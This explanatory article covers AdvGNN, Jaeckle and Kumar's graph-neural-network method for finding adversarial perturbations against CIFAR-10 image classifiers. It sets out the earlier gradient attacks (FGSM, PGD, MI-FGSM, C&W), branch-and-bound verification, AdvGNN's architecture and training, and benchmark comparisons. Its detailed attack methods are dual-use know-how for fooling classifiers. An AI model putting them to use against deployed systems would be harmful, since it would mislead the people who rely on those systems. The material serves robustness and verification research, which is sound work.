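# AdvGNN: Jaeckle and Kumar's use of graph neural networks to find adversarial examples

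## Before 2021: searching for counterexamples and proving there are none

AdvGNN is a method for finding small changes to an image that make an image classifier misclassify it. Florian Jaeckle and M. Pawan Kumar (2021), of the OVAL research group at the University of Oxford, introduced it in *Generating adversarial examples with graph neural networks*. It uses a graph neural network (GNN), which passes learned messages between connected nodes of a graph. The graph has the same shape as the classifier under attack, and the GNN proposes each step of the search. The method builds on two older lines of research, attacks, which search for an input that a classifier gets wrong, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no such input exists.

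A classifier takes an image, represented as a list of numbers $x$, and returns a score $s_i(x)$ for each class $i$. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a misclassified input within a small permitted distance of a correctly classified image. *Towards Robust Neural Networks* (Lu, 2021) reproduces a typical case, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a pig with 91% confidence. With faint noise added, the network labels the photograph an airliner with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to the human eye.

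Nobody has a rigorous definition of "looks identical", so researchers use simple substitutes. The relevant one here is a limit on how much any single input value can change, called the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. The permitted inputs form a box around the original image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

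AdvGNN and the attacks it competes with are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. They are also targeted: the attacker fixes in advance a wrong class $\hat y$ that should overtake the true class $y$. A network, an image, its true class, a wrong target class and a perturbation size together make up one test case, which verification researchers call a property. The property holds if $\hat y$ never overtakes $y$ anywhere in the box. The quantity to watch is the adversarial loss,

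$$L(x', y, \hat y) = s_{\hat y}(x') - s_y(x'),$$

the score of the wrong class minus the score of the true one. It starts out negative, and an attack tries to push it up to zero. Jaeckle and Kumar count $L \ge 0$ as success, while Jaeckle (2022), in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, requires $L > 0$. The two rules differ only when the scores tie exactly.

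### Attacks that follow the gradient

The oldest attack in this family is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y, \hat y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If $L$ were linear across the box, this single step would reach the best point in it. Real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away.

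Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues in 2018, recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y, \hat y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the box $B(x,\varepsilon)$, which sets any out-of-range value to the nearest bound. The method is called descent because it descends on $-L$, which is the same as climbing on $L$.

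In the same year Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running average that keeps the search from changing course at every local wrinkle. Their method, MI-FGSM, makes two updates per step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y, \hat y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y, \hat y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep, and the division puts successive gradients on a common scale. The original MI-FGSM starts at the image itself and takes $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, so it cannot leave the box and the projection has no effect.

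Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack (C&W) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The version that Jaeckle and Kumar used for comparison minimises $c \cdot F(x+v) + \lVert (v-\tau)^+ \rVert_1$ over perturbations $v$. Here $F$ is an easier substitute for the condition that the network misclassifies $x+v$, and the second term penalises only the part of $v$ that exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

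All of these searches climb an objective with many local maxima, and where a search ends depends heavily on where it starts. If PGD always starts at the original image, it follows the same path every time, so rerunning a failed attack doesn't help. The usual remedy is to restart from a random point in the box. More steps and more restarts both tend to make PGD stronger, but they take more computing time.

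Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the input it found. When an attack fails, the box may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have been too weak to find one. The usual robustness score, which counts the test images on which an attack fails within a time limit, has the same weakness. Lu notes that several training methods that seemed to give state-of-the-art robustness proved ineffective once researchers tried stronger or different attacks. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the same problem in ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

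### Branch and bound

Given enough time, complete verification either proves a property or returns a counterexample, the verification term for an adversarial example. The 2017 paper, also from Kumar's group, showed that several existing verifiers were special cases of branch and bound, an optimisation technique from 1960. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) developed the approach further. The account below describes the version for networks whose neurons apply the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$.

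Verification methods first build the property into the network by adding a layer that subtracts the wrong class's score from the true class's score. The resulting network has a single output, $f(x) = s_y(x) - s_{\hat y}(x)$, which is the adversarial loss with its sign reversed. The property holds exactly when $f(x) \ge 0$ for every $x$ in the box, so checking it only requires the sign of the minimum of $f$. Gradient descent may reach this minimum but cannot prove that it has, because a lower value may exist elsewhere in the box. Finding the minimum exactly is NP-hard. Branch and bound approaches it by tightening a lower and an upper bound on its value.

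It starts with bounds on each neuron. The box gives a lower and an upper limit for every input value, and interval arithmetic carries these limits forward one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer lie between $l_k$ and $u_k$, the lowest possible input to neuron $j$ of the next layer is

$$\hat l_j = \sum_k \big(\max(W_{jk},0)\, l_k + \min(W_{jk},0)\, u_k\big) + b_j,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases. Positive weights take the lower limit and negative weights the upper one; swapping the two gives the highest possible input. These limits are safe but often loose, since they treat the incoming values as if each could reach its extreme independently of the others.

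The bounds divide the ReLUs into three groups. A neuron whose input can never be positive outputs 0 throughout the box, and one whose input can never be negative passes it on unchanged. The rest are ambiguous. Only these make the network's minimum over the box hard to find, because without them the network would be linear there and its minimum easy to compute.

For those, the verifier replaces the ReLU by a convex relaxation, an easier object that contains every behaviour of the original. Suppose an ambiguous neuron has input $\hat z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $z$. The relaxation keeps three inequalities:

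$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $z$ against $\hat z$, the ReLU is a bent line, and the inequalities allow every point in the triangle formed by that line and the straight segment joining its two ends. Researchers call this the Planet relaxation, after the verifier in which Rüdiger Ehlers introduced it in 2017. The triangle's area is $u|l|/2$, so looser bounds on the neuron make the relaxation looser.

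With every ambiguous ReLU relaxed, minimising $f$ becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle exactly. The relaxed problem allows every combination of neuron outputs that the real network can produce, plus others that it can't, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is at or above zero, the property is proved. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may come from a combination of outputs that the real network never produces.

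An upper bound on the minimum takes much less computation. Running the real network on any input from the box gives one, because the minimum cannot exceed the network's output for that input. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Lu and Kumar took the input values from the solution of the linear program and ran the network on them.

When the two bounds do not determine the sign of the minimum, the verifier picks an ambiguous ReLU and splits the problem in two. In one subproblem the neuron's input is at most zero and its output is 0, and in the other the input is at least zero and the output equals it. The triangle for that neuron disappears in both, and the bounds on later neurons usually tighten, which shrinks their triangles. A verifier can also halve the input box, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes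 this as inefficient when the input has many dimensions, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072.

The verifier then computes bounds for both subproblems. It discards, or prunes, any whose lower bound proves it safe, puts the others back on the list, and picks the next one to split. When the list is empty, the property is proved. In the worst case, the verifier has to check every combination of on and off states, a number that doubles with each ambiguous neuron. To be complete, the bounding method must also detect combinations of splits that no input can satisfy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, showed that a family of fast bounding methods, used alone, misses such cases and so does not guarantee completeness. They used the linear program only where this check required it, and reported a speed-up of about 30 times over basic verifiers that solve a linear program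 for every subproblem.

### Where a counterexample ends the search

The procedure uses the upper bound to falsify a property, which means showing that it fails by finding a counterexample. Any input with $f(x) < 0$ is a counterexample, so the procedure can stop when it finds one, however many subproblems remain. Bunel and colleagues point out that every feasible point gives a valid upper bound, so a heuristic method such as PGD or any other attack is good enough for computing it.

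Early verifiers varied in how much they used this. Reluplex (2017) keeps a tentative value for every neuron and repeatedly repairs the values that violate a constraint. Bunel and colleagues interpret these repairs as a search for a negative upper bound. Planet, by contrast, returned a counterexample only after fixing the state of every ReLU.

An upper bound does not help to verify a true property. In ordinary optimisation, a good upper bound speeds up pruning because any part of the problem whose lower bound exceeds it can be discarded. Verification already uses zero as the threshold for pruning, and when the property is true, every input gives a value of zero or more, so no attack can lower that threshold. The proof therefore depends entirely on the lower bounds, and Jaeckle calls computing them the main bottleneck of branch and bound. Nobody knows beforehand whether a property is true,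 and if it is, time spent on an attack is wasted.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show both cases. Let

$$f(x) = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

with the property that $f(x) \ge 0$ throughout. To the left of zero both ReLUs are off and $f(x) = c$. To the right, $f(x) = c + x$. The true minimum is therefore $c$, but a verifier has to get there by the steps above.

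Take $c = 0.2$ first, which makes the property true. The inputs to the two neurons range over $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$, so both are ambiguous. Interval arithmetic alone puts the first output at 0 or more and the second at 1 or less, for a lower bound of $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$. The relaxation does better. Minimising $f$ pushes the first output down to $\max(0, 2x)$ and the second up to the top edge of its triangle, $(x+1)/2$. The relaxed objective is then

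$$0.2 + \max(0, 2x) - \frac{x+1}{2},$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$, where it equals $-0.3$. The solver got there by giving the second neuron an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, which no ReLU does. Running the real network at $x = 0$ gives 0.2. The minimum lies somewhere between $-0.3$ and 0.2, and the result is inconclusive.

The verifier now splits the second ReLU at $x = 0$. On the left half, this ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at least 0, so the lower bound is 0.2. On the right half, it outputs $x$ and the first outputs at least $2x$, so $f(x) \ge 0.2 + x \ge 0.2$. The verifier prunes both halves, which proves the property after one split. An attack on the same network would not have helped prove the property. Gradient descent on $f$ from $x = 0.5$, in steps of 0.25, gives the values 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2 and then stalls. The last value is the true minimum, but the descent does not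 prove that.

With $c = -0.1$ the property is false. The relaxation now gives a lower bound of $-0.6$, which is again inconclusive because a loose relaxation of a true property could also give a negative bound. Gradient descent from the same starting point reaches $f(0.5) = 0.4$, $f(0.25) = 0.15$ and $f(0) = -0.1$. The last value is negative, so $x = 0$ is a counterexample and the search ends before any split. The linear program would have led to the same input in this small network, because its solution is also at $x = 0$. In a larger network the relaxed solution may not lead to a real counterexample, so a dedicated search can help.

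### A GNN that chooses the splits

In the example, either ReLU was a good one to split. A real network can have thousands of candidates, and a few bad early choices can multiply the number of subproblems. The best simple rule, strong branching, computes the lower bounds each candidate split would give and picks the split that improves them most. It needs few splits, but choosing each one takes far too long. Practical verifiers therefore used hand-designed shortcuts, such as the BaBSR rule of Bunel and colleagues, which ranks the ambiguous ReLUs by a quick estimate of how much splitting each one would improve the bounds.

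Lu and Kumar trained a GNN, the direct predecessor of AdvGNN, to imitate strong branching with far less computation. Their GNN has one node for every neuron of the network under verification, and its edges carry that network's weights. Each node's initial features are simple, such as the neuron's current bounds and its values in the solution of the linear program. The GNN then passes messages through the graph layer by layer, first forward and then backward. The forward pass reflects how a neuron's bounds depend on earlier layers, and the backward pass reflects how a split changes the relaxations in later layers. A small network then scores each candidate, and the verifier splits the one with the highest score. Nodes of the same kind share learned parameters, so a GNN trained on one network can run on another of a different size.

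For training, Lu and Kumar measured the quality of a split by how far it lifts the lower bound towards zero. If the problem has lower bound $l_D < 0$ and the two subproblems have bounds $l_1$ and $l_2$, the measure is

$$m = \frac{\min(l_1, 0) + \min(l_2, 0) - 2\,l_D}{-2\,l_D}.$$

The measure $m$ runs from 0, for a useless split, to 1, for a split that settles both halves. In the example with $c = 0.2$, the values are $l_D = -0.3$ and $l_1 = l_2 = 0.2$, which gives $m = 1$. The GNN learned to rank splits with high $m$ above splits with low $m$. Whenever the GNN's choice improved the bound too little, the verifier instead used a hand-designed rule that took little compute.

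They tested the GNN on three small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They had trained it on the Base model, but not on the Wide model, which has more neurons per layer, or the Deep model, which has more layers. The table gives averages for BaBSR and the GNN. The branch counts cover only the properties that every method in the comparison solved.

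| Properties | BaBSR, time (s) | GNN, time (s) | BaBSR, branches | GNN, branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 545 | 273 | 579 | 286 |
| Base, medium | 1,370 | 592 | 1,405 | 583 |
| Base, hard | 3,128 | 1,577 | 2,494 | 995 |
| Wide | 4,137 | 2,368 | 843 | 387 |
| Deep | 4,016 | 2,309 | 417 | 209 |

The GNN cut the number of branches by half or more on every set. Running time fell by about half or more on the Base model and by a little over 40% on the two larger models. On the hard Base properties, the share that timed out fell from 41% to 22%. A variant that kept adjusting the GNN during each verification run did somewhat better.

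These gains concern proofs. Lu and Kumar chose the perturbation sizes so that BaBSR either proved each property or ran out of time, which excluded every property it could show to be false. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about finding counterexamples, which Jaeckle and Kumar took up next. AdvGNN keeps the forward and backward passes and the graph in the shape of the classifier, but its GNN outputs a direction in which to move the image.

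## 2021: how AdvGNN chooses each step

AdvGNN involves two neural networks. One is the target, an ordinary image classifier whose weights stay fixed. The other is a GNN, which the attacker uses to choose the direction of each step. The rest of the search works as in PGD.

### The argument for learned passes

At each step, PGD runs the current image forward through the target to get the class scores, then works backward from the scores to the pixels with the chain rule to get the gradient. Jaeckle and Kumar observe that several other attacks, including C&W, make much the same two passes. Standard optimisation algorithms use the same form of these passes for every kind of problem, so they can't take advantage of regularities in attack problems. A white-box attacker also has information that PGD never uses, such as the range of values each neuron can take over the box. Jaeckle and Kumar propose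 keeping the two passes, adding learnable parameters to them, and fitting those parameters to a training set of attack problems.

Other researchers had already used learning to generate adversarial examples, but without an iterative search. In 2017 Baluja and Fischer trained a second network to turn an image directly into an adversarial version, and in 2018 Xiao and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. Jaeckle and Kumar object that generative attacks ignore the step-by-step structure of optimisation, and so often fail to find adversarial examples very close to the original image. This is plausible, because if only a tiny part of the box contains adversarial examples, a generative network has to land there in one step, while an iterative attack can recompute the gradient after every move and correct its course. But Jaeckle and Kumar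 didn't test this claim by running a generative attack in their experiments.

### The graph and its features

AdvGNN uses the same kind of graph as Lu and Kumar's GNN, with a node for every input value and every neuron of the target. For the Base model, the layer sizes give 3,072 input nodes, 3,172 hidden nodes and 10 output nodes. Each node starts with a short list of numbers, called features, which come from the gradient at the current point, the bounds on each neuron, and the solution of a convex relaxation. An input node has five features and every other node has three, all listed in an appendix to Jaeckle's thesis.

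| Feature | Which nodes | Depends on the current point? |
|---|---|---|
| Current value of the input, $x^t$ | Input | Yes |
| Sign of the gradient of $L$ | Input | Yes |
| Lower and upper bound, $l$ and $u$ | All | No |
| Value in the relaxed solution, $x^{lp}$ | Input | No |
| Dual variable, $\rho$ | Hidden and output | No |

The bounds for input nodes are the sides of the box. For the other nodes, Jaeckle computes bounds with both interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's 2018 method, and keeps the tighter result for each neuron.

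The last two features in the table come from the triangle-shaped relaxation of the ReLU that verifiers use. Solving the relaxed problem exactly with a linear program would be slow, so Jaeckle uses a faster approximate method that Bunel, De Palma and colleagues published in 2020. In the relaxed problem, the input $\hat z_k$ to each hidden layer's ReLUs appears twice, once as the result of the previous layer and once as the starting point for the next. The method makes two separate copies, $\hat z_{A,k}$ and $\hat z_{B,k}$. It lets them differ, but attaches a price $\rho_k$ to the difference:

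$$q(\rho) = \min\Big[\hat z_{A,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^\top\big(\hat z_{B,k} - \hat z_{A,k}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat z_{A,n}$ is the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. The minimization now splits into small independent problems. For any multipliers $\rho$, $q(\rho)$ is a valid lower bound, because the copies agree in every solution of the relaxed problem, which makes the multiplier terms zero. The method then adjusts $\rho$ for 100 steps to raise this bound.

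A verifier would use the bound itself, but AdvGNN uses two by-products of computing it. The dual variable $\rho_k[i]$ roughly measures how strongly the relaxed minimum depends on neuron $i$ of layer $k$. The input $x^{lp}$ is the worst-case image for the relaxed problem. The real network may behave quite differently there, but $x^{lp}$ depends on the whole box, while a gradient only describes the network near one point.

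For example, a pixel might be allowed to range from 0.40 to 0.46 and currently stand at 0.45. If its gradient is positive, PGD raises the pixel's value. The GNN receives the same gradient sign, but its inputs also show that the pixel has almost no room left to rise and that its value in the relaxed solution is 0.40. Training determines how much weight the GNN gives each input.

The bounds and relaxation features do not depend on the current point, so they only need to be computed once per property. This still takes time that PGD does not spend. Jaeckle and Kumar acknowledge a trade-off between how expressive the features are and how fast they are to compute, and they also tried a version with a faster relaxation. They do not state whether the running times they report for AdvGNN include computing the features. If the times exclude this step, the comparison with other attacks would favour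 AdvGNN.

### Passing messages forward and backward

A small network with two layers first turns each node's features $f_k[i]$ into an embedding, a longer list of learned numbers:

$$\mu_k[i] = \mathrm{relu}\big(\Theta_1\,\mathrm{relu}(\Theta_0 f_k[i])\big).$$

Input nodes and other nodes have separate versions of this network because their feature lists differ in length and content. In Jaeckle and Kumar's experiments, every embedding has $p = 32$ entries.

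At this stage a node's embedding reflects only its own features. In the forward pass, information moves from the image towards the class scores:

$$\mu'_k[i] = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\Theta^{for}_1 \mu_k[i] + \Theta^{for}_2\Big(\sum_j W_k[i,j]\,\mu_{k-1}[j] + b_k[i]\Big) + \Theta^{for}_3\,\frac{1}{Q_k[i]}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mu_{k-1}[j]\Big).$$

The three $\Theta^{for}$ matrices are learned, and each measures 32 by 32. They multiply the following:

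- $\Theta^{for}_1$ multiplies the node's own embedding, so the node can keep what it already has.
- $\Theta^{for}_2$ multiplies a weighted sum of the previous layer's embeddings. The weights $W_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are the target's own, so this term copies what the target does when it classifies an image, except that 32 numbers travel along each edge in place of one.
- $\Theta^{for}_3$ multiplies a plain average over $N(i)$, the nodes in the previous layer that connect to node $i$. There are $Q_k[i]$ of them, and all count equally, however strong the connection.

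The backward pass then carries information from the scores to the image:

$$\mu_k[i] = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\Theta^{back}_1 \mu'_k[i] + \Theta^{back}_2 \sum_j W_{k+1}[j,i]\big(\mu'_{k+1}[j] - b_{k+1}[j]\big) + \Theta^{back}_3\,\frac{1}{Q'_k[i]}\sum_{j \in N'(i)} \mu'_{k+1}[j]\Big).$$

It has the same three ingredients, with $N'(i)$ and $Q'_k[i]$ now referring to the next layer. The sum runs over the target's weights in reverse, from each neuron back to the neurons that feed it. Backpropagation uses the weights in the same way to compute a gradient, although it does not subtract the bias. (Jaeckle and Kumar's printed equations attach the forward bias and the neighbour counts to different layers; the indices above follow their verbal definitions.)

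Jaeckle and Kumar use one forward pass and one backward pass per step, and state that this is enough for every node to influence every other. That holds only if each pass updates the layers in order, using the embeddings just updated in the neighbouring layer. Information from any pixel can then travel up to the scores and back down to any other pixel.

### From embeddings to a new image

After the backward pass, the GNN reads its answer from the input nodes. A learned row of 32 numbers, $\Theta^{out}$, turns each input node's embedding into a single number, $\tilde x[i] = \Theta^{out}\mu_0[i]$. Together these numbers form the direction $\tilde x$, and the attack takes a step:

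$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t + \alpha \tilde x\big).$$

This is PGD's update with $\tilde x$ in place of the sign of the gradient. An entry of $\tilde x$ can differ in sign from the gradient, so the attack can move a pixel in the opposite direction to its gradient. The entry can also have any size, whereas PGD moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$ unless the gradient is zero or the box limits the step. Jaeckle and Kumar set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

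Jaeckle and Kumar run a small GNN many times, with a new gradient at each point. In principle, a GNN could output a direction that leads straight to the best point in the box, but they expected that this would take a very large GNN, which would be too slow to run.

An AdvGNN step still takes more computation than a PGD step. The gradient sign is one of the features, so AdvGNN does everything PGD does and then runs the GNN's own two passes, with 32 numbers per neuron. It can find adversarial examples sooner than PGD only if it needs considerably fewer steps.

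### Running one GNN on different targets

As in Lu and Kumar's GNN, all hidden and output nodes share one embedding network, and the message-passing matrices are the same throughout the graph. With embeddings of 32 numbers, the equations above contain roughly 8,500 learned parameters, compared with about 106,000 in the Base model, which the GNN attacks. The GNN has the same number of parameters when it attacks a larger network, such as the Wide model, with 6,244 hidden neurons, or the Deep model, with 6,756.

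A GNN that can run on a new network may still work badly on it, partly because neurons in different networks have different numbers of neighbours. A neuron in the first fully connected layer receives input from 1,024 neurons in the Base model and 2,048 in the Wide model. If the GNN added up the neighbours' embeddings, similar neighbours would produce a total about twice as large on the Wide model, and matrices fitted to the Base model would receive larger inputs than they were fitted for. Dividing by the number of neighbours removes that difference. This corrects only the plain average, and the size of the term with the target's weights still depends on how large those weights are.

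Jaeckle and Kumar ran the GNN on the Wide model without further training. For the Deep model, they trained it for another 15 minutes on 300 images that were not in the test set.

### Training over 40 steps

Lu and Kumar's earlier GNN learned to imitate strong branching, a slow method that already made good choices. AdvGNN has no such teacher, because nobody has a slow method that reliably gives the best direction. It learns from the adversarial loss along its own path. From a random starting point $j$ for training property $i$, the GNN takes 40 steps, and the training loss is

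$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = -\sum_{t=1}^{40} 0.9^t\, L\big(x^{i,j,t}, y^i, \hat y^i\big).$$

The minus sign turns a high adversarial loss, which the attacker wants, into a low training loss. The full objective sums this training loss over all training properties and several random starting points for each. The optimiser Adam then adjusts the GNN's parameters to reduce the total.

Summing over many steps matters because the best single step may lead to a point that later steps can't improve. A GNN trained only on the next step would learn to increase the objective as much as possible right away. With a horizon of 40, it can learn to take a worse step that leads to better points later.

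The decay factor limits how long it can wait. The first step has weight 0.9, the tenth about 0.35, the twentieth about 0.12 and the fortieth about 0.015. All 40 weights add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} 0.9^t = 9\,(1 - 0.9^{40}) \approx 8.87,$$

and the first ten add up to $9(1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 5.86$, about two thirds of the total. The last ten carry less than 3%. Training therefore favours a GNN that makes quick progress over one that ends slightly higher after 40 steps. The early directions matter even more than these weights suggest, because the first direction affects all 40 points on the path and the last affects only one. With a factor closer to 1, the end of the path would count for more. Jaeckle and Kumar compare the factor to the discount rate in reinforcement learning, which makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

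This objective differs from the attacker's goal. An attack succeeds as soon as $L$ reaches zero, and raising $L$ further has no benefit. The training loss has no such threshold. At a given step, raising $L$ from $-5$ to $-4$ counts as much as raising it from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, although only the second change produces an adversarial example. A smooth measure of progress is much easier to train on than a count of successes, but a GNN can improve on it without finding any more adversarial examples.

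The choice of training properties reduces this problem somewhat. Jaeckle and Kumar used 2,500 training properties on the Base model, with CIFAR-10 test images that they kept out of the evaluation. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation size at which PGD, with 100 restarts of 1,000 steps, could find an adversarial example. Every training property therefore has an adversarial example, though usually not one that is easy to find. For the evaluation set, they gave PGD 20,000 restarts of 2,000 steps. The shorter search probably missed some adversarial examples at small perturbation sizes, which would make the training properties somewhat easier than the evaluation properties.

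Jaeckle and Kumar trained the GNNs using Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.01, which they divided by ten after 20, 30 and 35 passes through the data. They used a weight decay of 0.001 to discourage large parameters. They also released the training code and the trained GNNs.

### Reproducing PGD exactly

Jaeckle and Kumar show that AdvGNN generalises earlier attacks by proving (Proposition 1) that it can simulate FGSM, PGD and I-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM from 2016. For the proof, they choose parameters that make the GNN output only the sign of the gradient.

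Only two entries per embedding are necessary. Let $s$ be the gradient sign at some pixel, which is the second of the input node's five features. Choose $\Theta_0$ so that it ignores the other four features and produces the pair $(s, -s)$:

$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ReLU then replaces the negative entry with 0. This would erase every negative sign if there were only one entry, so one of the two entries records positive signs and the other records negative ones.

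Now let $\Theta_1$, $\Theta^{for}_1$ and $\Theta^{back}_1$ be identity matrices, which leave an embedding unchanged. Set the other four message matrices to zero, so that no information arrives from neighbours. The embedding no longer has negative entries, so the remaining ReLUs do not change it. Let $\Theta^{out} = (1, -1)$, which subtracts the second entry from the first.

| Stage | $s = +1$ | $s = -1$ |
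|---|---|---|
| After $\Theta_0$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| After the ReLU | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| After $\Theta_1$ and both passes | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Output $\tilde x$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $0 - 1 = -1$ |

A gradient of exactly zero gives $(0, 0)$ and an output of 0. In every case $\tilde x = s$, and the AdvGNN update becomes the PGD update. One step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image is FGSM, and repeated smaller steps give PGD or I-FGSM, depending on where the search starts. A GNN with 32 entries per embedding can do the same by setting the other 30 to zero. The proof in the 2021 appendix mistakenly selected the fourth feature, the pixel's upper bound. Jaeckle corrected this in his thesis.

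The proposition does not extend to MI-FGSM, the attack with momentum. AdvGNN's features describe only the current point, not earlier gradients. Two MI-FGSM searches that reach the same point by different routes can then move in different directions, because their running averages of gradients differ. AdvGNN would output the same direction for both, so no choice of parameters can make it reproduce MI-FGSM exactly.

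Even for PGD, the proposition shows only that suitable parameters exist, so the best possible AdvGNN is at least as good as PGD, step for step. Training may not find those parameters. It starts from different ones, adjusts them on 2,500 properties of one small network, and minimises a loss that only approximates the attacker's goal. The trained GNN could therefore do worse than the simple construction above, particularly on a network not used in training. The proposition also does not account for computing time. A GNN that imitated PGD perfectly would take longer to find the same adversarial examples, because it would compute the same gradients and then spend extra time copying their signs.

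## 2021 to 2022: how AdvGNN compared with PGD and other attacks

Jaeckle and Kumar tested whether AdvGNN saves enough steps to make up for the extra computation each step takes. They first built a new test set because they thought the usual comparisons hid most of the differences between attacks.

### A harder test set

Researchers usually fix one perturbation size for all images and count how many images each attack causes the network to misclassify. At any given size, some images have no adversarial example within the allowed perturbations, so every attack fails on them. Others have so many that every attack succeeds almost at once. Suppose that out of 100 images, 50 have no adversarial example, 45 are easy and 5 are hard. An attack that succeeds on all the easy and hard images scores 50%, and one that succeeds only on the easy images scores 45%. The scores are similar even though the first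 attack is clearly stronger.

Jaeckle and Kumar instead gave each image its own perturbation size, chosen so that adversarial examples exist but are rare. They took CIFAR-10 test images that the target network classified correctly and picked a wrong class at random for each. They then used binary search to find the smallest size at which PGD could make the network predict that class. The search keeps a lower value $l$, initially 0, at which PGD has failed, and an upper value $u$, initially 0.5, at which it has succeeded. Each round tries the midpoint and replaces $l$ if PGD fails or $u$ if it succeeds. The search stops when the gap is below 0.001, which takes nine rounds. Jaeckle and Kumar counted a size as a failure only after 20,000 PGD runs, totalling 40 million steps, had all failed.

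For example, suppose PGD can find an adversarial example for some image at any perturbation size from 0.13 upwards. The search succeeds at 0.25, fails at 0.125, succeeds at 0.1875, and continues until $l \approx 0.1299$ and $u \approx 0.1309$. The size to record is $u$, where PGD found an adversarial example, but the algorithm as printed records the last size tried, 0.1299, where PGD found none. Jaeckle and Kumar state that every property in the test set has an adversarial example, so this may be an error only in the printed version.

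The final test set has 641 properties for the Base model, 303 for the Wide model and 250 for the Deep model. Another 50 properties on the Base model served as a validation set for tuning the attacks.

Using PGD to choose the sizes makes the comparison with PGD somewhat unfair. Suppose two attacks are equally strong overall but struggle on different images. If each size is set where the first attack only just succeeds, every property will be hard for the first attack but some will be easy for the second, so the second will look stronger than it is. PGD's poor results below partly result from this selection. MI-FGSM+, the strengthened attack with momentum, was not used to choose the sizes, so it gives a fairer comparison, although it also moves by gradient signs and may share some of PGD's weaknesses.

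### Tuning the competing attacks

Each attack had 100 seconds per property on one Nvidia Titan V GPU. Most of the attacks start from random points, so Jaeckle and Kumar ran every experiment with three random seeds and reported the averages.

Jaeckle and Kumar tuned the three competing attacks on the validation set and chose 100 steps per restart for PGD. The paper gives PGD's step size as 0.1, but 0.01 did better in the tuning results in Jaeckle's thesis. PGD timed out on 84% of the validation properties at 0.01 and 98% at 0.1. Its timeout rate on the Base test set was 83%, so 0.1 is probably a misprint for 0.01.

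The original MI-FGSM found no adversarial examples on the validation set, whatever its settings. Jaeckle attributes this to adversarial examples often lying near the edge of the box in at least one dimension. MI-FGSM's steps add up to exactly $\varepsilon$, so it reaches an edge only if they all go in the same direction. MI-FGSM+ removes this restriction with random starting points and a separately tuned step size. With 100 steps per restart, a step size of 0.1 and a momentum factor of 0.5, it timed out on 31% of validation properties, while every other combination timed out on at least 50%. Since 0.1 was the largest step size in the search, a larger one might have worked better.

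C&W has six settings, too many to try in every combination, so Jaeckle adjusted them one at a time over three rounds. He judged the settings by the average size of the smallest successful perturbation. But the test measured how quickly an attack succeeded at a given perturbation size, and C&W stopped as soon as it succeeded. Jaeckle therefore tuned C&W for a different task from the one in the test, which may partly explain its very weak performance.

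### Results on the three models

The table shows the mean time per property and the timeout rate, which is the share of properties on which an attack found no adversarial example within 100 seconds.

| Attack | Base, time (s) | Base, timeouts | Wide, time (s) | Wide, timeouts | Deep, time (s) | Deep, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.4 | 83.0% | 80.4 | 75.4% | 84.3 | 80.5% |
| MI-FGSM+ | 40.4 | 27.1% | 31.1 | 20.5% | 60.6 | 47.9% |
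| C&W | 97.4 | 95.2% | 96.4 | 93.7% | 99.3 | 97.6% |
| AdvGNN | 13.5 | 9.4% | 24.1 | 18.5% | 51.7 | 43.2% |

AdvGNN had the lowest mean time and the fewest timeouts on all three models. It also solved the largest share of properties at every time limit up to 100 seconds.

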